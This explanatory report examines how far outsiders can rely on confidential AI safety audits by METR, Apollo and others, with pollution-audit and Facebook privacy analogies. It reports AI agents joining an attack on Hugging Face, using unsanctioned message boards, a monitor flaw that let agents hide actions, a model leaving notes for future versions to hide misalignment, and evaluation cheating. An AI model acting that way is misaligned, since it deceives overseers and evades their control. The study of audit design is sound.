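Materiality matters most to an outsider deciding how far to rely on the verdict. But as METR words it, the criterion covers only redactions that affect METR's disagreements with the developer. Outsiders also need to know when METR agrees with a claim because of something they cannot see. METR went further in the pilot. It identified the redacted details that mattered to its assessment, which concerned how much more computing power had gone into training Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. It also disclosed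 that redacted information had helped persuade it that the low rating applied to Opus 4.1.

The four criteria don't cover information that was never in the developer's report. METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about Opus 4.6, and some of Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop or downgrade its objections. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published those answers. A reader who learns only that five passages are missing will therefore underestimate how much of the evidence is confidential.

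In one of its private answers, Anthropic told METR that a published experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated a worrying ability of the model. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Outsiders learned of the problem only because METR mentioned it.

METR itself made one change during Anthropic's review of the text. It had written that Opus 4.6 might differ too much from its predecessor for the predecessor's good behaviour to be strong evidence about the new model. METR rephrased this to reveal less about the changes in scale and training, and reported that the missing details did not matter to its major conclusions. The published text still includes this doubt, but readers can't judge how serious it is without knowing how large the changes were.

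Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, which METR attributed to the process still being a pilot. METR hoped to limit such rights to redaction in future. But Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the review that it was taking place. If METR had announced the review and then published nothing, outsiders would have had good reason to suspect a veto.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

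METR published its most critical review of this period in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

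METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields.

The full explanation is much more useful than the headline, which gave only another favourable verdict. It shows that METR could find a developer's argument inadequate and that this finding could reach the public. It also identifies the evidence that changed METR's mind. Most of that evidence did not come from Anthropic's confidential files, so an outsider who doubts METR's reading of the survey can still accept the verdict based on the other evidence.

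As it had in March, METR published one review of the report as it first received it and another of a revised version, and recommended the original to readers. Publishing both is valuable because developers often correct mistakes after a reviewer points them out. If METR had published only the later review, Anthropic's first version would have looked better than it was, and readers would have underestimated how often such reports contain serious errors before an outsider checks them.

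### Leaving without a trace

METR had mostly judged one company's model or argument at a time until February and March 2026, when it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report.

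METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR (2026) later said it could set this upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed because the analysis was broad and its access was deep.

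The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. In a *redaction statement* at the top of the report, METR declared that, apart from any exceptions noted in the text, no company had redacted additional information important to METR's conclusions.

Such a statement reassures readers only if METR would have written a different one when the missing information was important. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that the company had redacted some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk, which is good evidence that it would. But in the May report, "important" meant highly relevant to METR's conclusions about risk, and METR described deciding what was highly relevant as a subjective judgement. It acknowledged that companies had removed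 several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that these removals did not affect the redaction statement.

Each company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR's executive summary names the four companies that took part but does not give the number that began. If there were only ever four, this right had no direct effect on what readers saw, but if a fifth had left after a worrying private report, the public conclusion would cover only the companies willing to stay.

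METR also admitted to the softening described in the previous section. Its work depends on good relationships with developers, and it wrote that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

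METR says these choices did not alter its conclusions, and most auditors would drop a claim they could not defend. The missing comparisons matter little to a legislator who wants to know whether the industry's agents are dangerous, but they are the information a hospital most needs when choosing between two developers. The hospital can't infer from their absence that the two are equally safe.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, it returned to the older terms, under which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. As in the pilot, both sides understood informally that the company would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But METR (2026) warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not interpret the evaluation as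 robust oversight.

The evaluation still reported unfavorable results, including a higher rate of cheating than METR had detected in any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made it hard to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half of the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, which it depended on more because its own measurement had failed.

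### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the investigators worked, including how their understanding changed as OpenAI gave them more data.

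The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and thought. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised questions in their first report, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They noted in their second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. OpenAI had chosen these with a simple search for agents that had used the agents' main message board.

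The wider search mattered because the original selection favoured agents whose behaviour already matched OpenAI's idea of the attack. The investigators tested the final collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that wrote them. They estimated that it included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The additional visits also corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought that a term in the agents' messages meant a project phase, but on their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a less accurate report in good faith, and no redaction statement would have revealed the problem.

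OpenAI set the period investigated, which ended on 13 July, although the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that date. The agreement listed seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. Outsiders might well care more about these than about the agents' reasoning.

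OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the company worked with METR and Redwood and that their assessment informed its own analysis. METR and Redwood did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so the mention is not an endorsement of OpenAI's account, though readers could easily take it as one.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures. In its redaction statement, METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important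 to the conclusions.

Separately from that statement, METR disclosed that it had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to other feedback from OpenAI. For the pilot and the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, by contrast, METR reported that the company's review had not changed its tone. A change of emphasis can affect what readers believe even if no facts are removed, so outsiders need to know about edits as well as redactions.

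METR also disclosed that it accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. METR acknowledged that this affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive claims. Any resulting error would probably favour OpenAI, but METR gave no examples that would help readers estimate its size.

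Many parts of the report are embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is only weak evidence that METR could publish an equally embarrassing finding from another review. The public already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could not have hidden it by withholding the report. An audit that uncovered an unknown problem would give a developer much more reason to use its rights.

### Have later events changed a "very low" rating?

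The Hugging Face attack did not contradict METR's agreement that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because the agents ran on OpenAI's models and the attack was not a catastrophe as Anthropic defines the term. In May, METR had also reaffirmed the rating for one kind of risk, the automation of research. In August, METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, but that disagreement concerned newer models and did not correct the earlier rating.

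The July attack weakened a reassurance in METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, and METR found this reassuring because it suggested that the company would also notice something worse. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and in its report on the July attack it set out to explain why its safeguards had failed. METR's June conclusion about automating research still holds, but outsiders should now place less weight on the reassurance about detection. METR had cautioned in June that a standard pre-release evaluation could not establish whether models were learning to evade detection.

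The attack also exposed a problem of scope, because an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. The prototype accounted for 1,074 of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest set, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 122. Even if METR's June evaluation was entirely right about GPT-5.6 Sol, readers may have learned little from it about what OpenAI's riskiest agents might do. The Frontier Risk Report was more likely to cover such a model because it examined companies' most capable internal systems, but its assessment period ended in March.

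A "very low" rating is hard to refute. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. If a year passes without one, the probability she gives to the lower figure rises only from 50% to 50.2%. A tenfold error in the rating would probably go unnoticed for decades. Outsiders will learn more about METR's judgement from its smaller claims, such as whether a developer can detect misbehaviour, because events can prove those wrong within weeks.

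Readers of such ratings may also count the same evidence twice. METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. A reader who was already reassured by the lack of incidents should therefore change their view less after reading METR's verdict.

### How likely was an unfavourable verdict?

Readers need some idea of this probability to know how much weight to give a favourable verdict. Between August 2025 and June 2026, METR reached a conclusion about the risk from particular models in six of these reviews (GPT-5, the pilot, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Opus 4.6, automated research and GPT-5.6 Sol), and all six conclusions were favourable.

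Six favourable verdicts out of six is a small sample. Even if METR published everything it concluded and the cases were independent, its true rate of unfavourable verdicts could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. The record also doesn't show that METR is lenient, because a perfect auditor would have passed all six if the risk from these models really was low.

METR's verdicts on individual claims are more informative. In the pilot, it judged 16 claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with 2. For Opus 4.6, it judged 15, agreeing with 10 and mostly agreeing with 4. It was uncertain about the remaining claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR did not disagree outright with any of the 31 claims, but the share it fully agreed with fell from 88% to 67%. The claims within each report are closely related,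 so these verdicts are weaker evidence than 31 separate audits would be, but they do show that METR's judgements vary with the evidence.

The two versions of the Opus 4.6 review are similarly helpful. METR listed the issues it had removed after Anthropic revised its report, including two significant ones, so readers can see what METR objected to before Anthropic responded. METR's statement in May that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone is even more useful, because it describes a case where the verdict would have been unfavourable.

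Redaction statements help much less with this estimate. Readers can learn from them whether something important is missing from a report that METR published, but if a developer blocked an unfavourable report, there would be no public redaction statement. In that case, the estimate depends on whether anybody would have known about the blocked report.

| Review | What the developer could do | Would outsiders have known? |
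|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Veto the review | Yes, if METR had announced it, as Anthropic allowed |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave before approving the release of its information | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Perhaps, since METR could still publish whatever depended only on public information |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | Redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms | Probably, since METR could describe the engagement |

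These terms show how a developer could have hidden a bad result, but not how often any developer did. To know that, readers would need a count of all the reviews METR began, including those that a developer left or blocked. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, and marks 12 as partnerships with a developer and 3 as having no company involvement. The list is a good record of what METR published, but it would not show any partnerships that ended without a published report.

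## Who decides what evaluators working inside AI companies may publish?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic was planning *embedded evaluation*, in which people from an outside organisation work inside a developer and use its internal systems. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, with access like an employee's. Reuters reported that OpenAI said, days after Amodei's statement, that assessors should have "editorial independence". A contract that honoured these pledges would not let a developer veto a report, a power Anthropic had over several of METR's reviews.

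Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

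However, two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters in October that, as recently as the 5th, both companies had wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters had also seen a type of contract already in use that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

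Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI denied the whole account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, as it normally did, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms are looser than those of June 2026, when OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

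Anthropic's policy gives new firms, which outsiders know least about, the least freedom to publish. Readers of a new firm's first report would have no track record by which to judge the firm, and would not know how much Anthropic had influenced the text.

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, may be in this position. Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator, but in October they were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, so Accenture could lose more than the evaluation fee if the relationship went badly. This appears to be the kind of conflict the open letter wanted to rule out. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

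Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reported that some critics mocked the idea that Accenture was qualified for the work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' qualifications needed much more standardisation. Without a standard, outsiders can't easily tell whether the critics are right.

### What companies can reasonably want to control

Embedded evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, since the same few organisations are likely to work for several developers. Reuters reported that the AI companies were discussing having an employee observe the evaluators as they work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

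Both precautions have drawbacks. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that outside evaluators are useful partly because they can build specialist expertise and apply it at many companies. A ban on working at two companies at once would make this harder, though less so if it applied to individuals rather than whole organisations. An observer may see the evaluators' test questions, which need to be kept from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025).

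Security is a stronger reason for companies to control what evaluators publish. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Publishing the details before OpenAI fixed that weakness would have been dangerous.

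OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in October. By then, OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. Security concerns can justify removing the details of an exploit, but it is much harder to see how they justify hiding that something was removed.

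Testing outside a company can go wrong. In August, OpenAI disclosed that two external testing partners had found incidents in which its models exceeded a test's intended limits. This is a good reason for developers to supervise how evaluators run dangerous models, but it has little to do with what evaluators publish afterwards.

Anthropic said it required approval of new firms' work because they still had to learn how its models operate. Newcomers do make mistakes, as METR and Redwood did at first with the Hugging Face transcripts, and Apollo accepts that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders can. But a company that can comment on a report can already correct misunderstandings, so a right to approve it adds only the power to stop the report after the evaluator has considered and rejected the company's corrections.

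### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, promising "deep access", including to some of the resources its own researchers use (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The details of the agreements vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; relevant data, test results and monitoring records; authorised staff | Two reports with independent conclusions; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
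| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One phase agreed; a second, on monitoring, awaiting agreement on scope | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its findings, according to OpenAI |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | Its findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
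| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Ongoing | Researchers placed at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own tools | Some findings as the work proceeds; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

*Reinforcement learning* is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. METR may choose what to investigate within the run it was given, which protects it from being steered towards easy tests. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment.

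The limit on what Transluce may publish matters because OpenAI's riskiest model may be one it never releases, like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed something similar in another prototype, the public would not see that result.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can speak to. He also noted that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Outsiders will therefore learn little about this from the reports, even favourable ones. He thought Goodfire's work seemed much like a contract job for OpenAI.

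### What Apollo's terms let a reader infer

Apollo published its terms in some detail, and it considers OpenAI's permission to do so an essential part of the agreement, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion when used inside OpenAI.
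4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Apollo named these claims and promised two reports before it had any results, so readers will notice if a report never appears or a claim is missing. That makes it much harder to end the work quietly, although nobody has set a date for the final report.

A pass is also more informative because a failing verdict was a real possibility from the start. OpenAI had already disclosed that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes with instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users.

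OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI keeps to this, the public will see unfavourable conclusions even when the evidence is withheld. Readers who see a published pass can then assume that a fail would have been published too. They still can't check Apollo's reasoning, and they can't easily tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise, since an unfavourable finding may also be dangerous to publish.

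Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how much they limit readers' ability to assess those conclusions. This was missing from the summer pilot. The manager can use the explanation to see whether a pass depends mostly on evidence she can read. But if Apollo has misread a confidential log, it will probably misjudge the log's importance too.

Evidence that OpenAI never hands over is harder to account for than evidence it redacts. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can list the questions it could not assess, but not the records it doesn't know about. Employee-level access would help it find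 those records.

Under the most unusual term, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI provides a *company attestation*, a formal statement that the information is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

An attestation commits the company to a statement that might otherwise have been one engineer's impression. If the statement turns out to be false, the company will find it harder to blame a misunderstanding. But the attestation is still the developer's own word and could be wrong, as Anthropic's answer to METR was in 2025. Facts that Apollo established itself deserve more weight.

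A refusal to attest reveals less if OpenAI would often refuse to confirm favourable facts too. Suppose an employee tells Apollo something important, and a reader thinks it equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable to OpenAI. If OpenAI would refuse to attest to 10% of favourable facts and 60% of unfavourable ones, then after a refusal the fact is 86% likely to be unfavourable. If cautious lawyers would refuse 50% of favourable facts and still 60% of unfavourable ones, that likelihood is only 55%. Outsiders could estimate these rates better if Apollo reported how many attestations it asked for and how many it got.

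Apollo also has to hear about a fact before it can ask OpenAI to attest to it. OpenAI chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), and formal conversations go on record. An employee who reveals a problem should therefore expect OpenAI to identify them.

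### When talking to evaluators looks dangerous

Some employees already had reason to worry about who decides what they may publish. On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had all worked on AI safety.

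Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but that it told him this only verbally and never specified what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

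Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

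In a fuller account on 9 October, OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

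OpenAI's finding also rests on confidential evidence. A company would probably defend the dismissals, and the dismissed employees would probably object, whether or not the dismissals were fair, so their statements alone give outsiders little evidence. If the researchers did leak valuable secrets, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act, and ignoring the leak would have made it harder to trust staff to work with outside evaluators.

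The effect on audits depends more on what the remaining employees believe than on who is right. Wang wrote that they would conclude anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI would presumably answer that employees who follow its policies have nothing to fear. But if Korbak never learned which of his messages broke those policies, his former colleagues may not know what is prohibited either, and their safest course is to say less.

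This can raise an auditor's false-pass rate even if the auditor works just as hard. Suppose the monitoring in the manager's example is unsound. The auditor's own tests have a 20% chance of revealing the fault, and an employee has a separate 50% chance of pointing it out. The auditor misses the fault only if both fail, so the false-pass rate is 0.80 × 0.50, or 0.40, as in the original case. If fear makes the employee only 10% likely to point out the fault, the rate rises to 0.72. A pass then raises the manager's credence from 0.70 to just over 0.75 instead of 0.85, which is barely enough for her to use the agent, and the audit is worth 0.17 units to her instead of 3.05.

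The auditor could truthfully state that it interviewed every employee it asked to see and that none of them raised a serious concern. Outsiders would also need to know whether those employees could speak without their managers finding out, which the published report would not show. METR's 2025 pilot at Anthropic did better on this point because METR could contact employees privately.

### Is one training run enough?

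In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the entire scope of Apollo's evaluation as part of one model's training. According to Infobae, outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their creators intend.

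Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, with its transcripts, its monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

These descriptions may be compatible. Chen confirmed that he meant the reinforcement learning run on which OpenAI had used the most computing power. Reinforcement learning is only one stage of training, so even a very large run can be part of one model's training. An OpenAI employee reportedly said that the "part" was a frontier model's entire training run, but the only account of this is in the Arabic-language El Badil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), and it is hard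 to reconcile with Chen's description.

Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, and OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI had narrowed the agreement or the two sides had interpreted it differently from the start. The second explanation is possible because the agreement limited Apollo to models, periods and questions that OpenAI had agreed to.

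The four claims require different evidence, so what Apollo needs depends more on the claims than on the size of the run. Apollo could learn a lot from the records of one large run about whether that run encouraged subversion. It could not learn from them whether earlier models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, which the third claim covers. An evaluator with records from only the training run could pass the first claim for one model, and readers might easily mistake this for a pass for OpenAI's models in general.

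The third claim also depends on the fourth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's models have attempted subversion in internal use, and Apollo finds no sign of it in the records. If the records would reveal an attempt 90% of the time, the reader's estimate should fall to 9%. If they would reveal one only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 41%. Apollo therefore needs enough access to test the monitoring as well as read its records.

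Chen's reply also suggests that METR and Apollo are examining the same run, so favourable reports from both would not be fully independent.

Nightingale, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, called the access "insufficient" in a memo and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. How the manager should respond to such a report depends on why the access fell short. If OpenAI would have set the same limits whether or not its models were safe, she should keep her probability that they are safe at 0.70. If she thinks OpenAI had a 30% chance of setting such limits with safe models and a 60% chance with unsafe ones, she should lower it to 0.54.

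An inconclusive report would also count in Apollo's favour, much as an earlier fail would, because an auditor that wanted to please OpenAI could have passed the narrow claim and mentioned the missing evidence only in a footnote.

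## What was found when confidential verdicts were later checked?

Outsiders have rarely been able to compare a verdict on frontier AI with the confidential evidence behind it, but researchers, regulators and journalists have sometimes done so in older fields. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). As part of the trial, independent engineers repeated the measurements behind pollution audits. Because the trial was randomised, more can be learned from it about why auditors err than from any single scandal.

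### A trial of pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes. The state's pollution regulator received the readings but did little to check how the auditor had got them.

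The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed four things over two years:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
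- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The table compares their readings with the auditors'. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

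| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Lowest possible false-pass rate | 65% | 14% |
| Highest credence that a pass could justify | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Under the old system, 44% of readings should have been reported as above the limit, but auditors reported only 15%. They must have passed at least 29 of every 44 readings above the limit, a false-pass rate of at least 65%. A pass should therefore have raised the probability that a reading was within the limit from 56% to at most 66%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 81%, and a pass became good evidence of compliance.

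These figures represent some auditors better than others because the researchers did not choose the old-system plants for re-measurement purely at random. They wanted to include auditors who worked under both systems, which allowed a comparison of the same firms' reports under each. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. An outsider who judged these firms by their qualifications would have trusted both sets of reports equally.

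Two signs of trouble were visible without any new measurements. The usual fee was less than the estimated cost of collecting and testing the samples, so some auditors probably weren't doing all the work. The readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For soot and other airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Anyone with a list of the auditors' results could have noticed the cluster without seeing the underlying files. There are too few AI audits to look for such patterns yet, but outsiders can compare an auditor's budget with the work it claims to have done.

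### Which of the four changes worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, and 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. Some would probably have failed on their own. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. If an outsider assigns the auditor but nobody repeats the measurements, the plant can bribe the auditor for a good report.

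Two findings offer clues about the separate effects. Pollution readings under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors also reported more accurately at old-system plants if engineers had recently re-measured one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that someone could now check any of their work.

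A funder who wants to improve AI audits therefore can't expect Gujarat's results from central payment alone. The surprise re-measurement would also be hard to copy, because testing whether a model would resist its developer's control in some future situation is much harder to repeat than measuring the same chimney ten days later. Re-measurement would work better for narrower claims, such as whether a monitor catches a known kind of misbehaviour.

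More accurate audits also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The 0.21 figure also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the results still persuaded the regulator to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015.

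The hospital manager's calculations omit this benefit because they hold the developer's conduct constant. If a developer fixes its monitoring because it expects an honest audit, the audit has helped the manager before she reads the verdict.

### Facebook's privacy programme

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a privacy complaint against Facebook with an order requiring outside assessments of the company's privacy programme every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, the Daily Herald reported. PwC (2018) concluded that in the two years to 11 February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

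PwC wrote the report for Facebook's managers and the FTC, and marked it highly confidential. The public got a redacted copy in 2018, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request. By then it was known that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of 87 million users. EPIC (2018) cited this figure alongside PwC's favourable conclusion.

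According to a complaint by the US markets regulator, the SEC (2019), Facebook learned of the transfer to Cambridge Analytica in December 2015, ten months into the period PwC assessed. Facebook decided that the transfer broke its rules and told those involved to delete the data. PwC therefore passed the controls for a period in which Facebook learned that those controls had failed to stop a large misuse of data.

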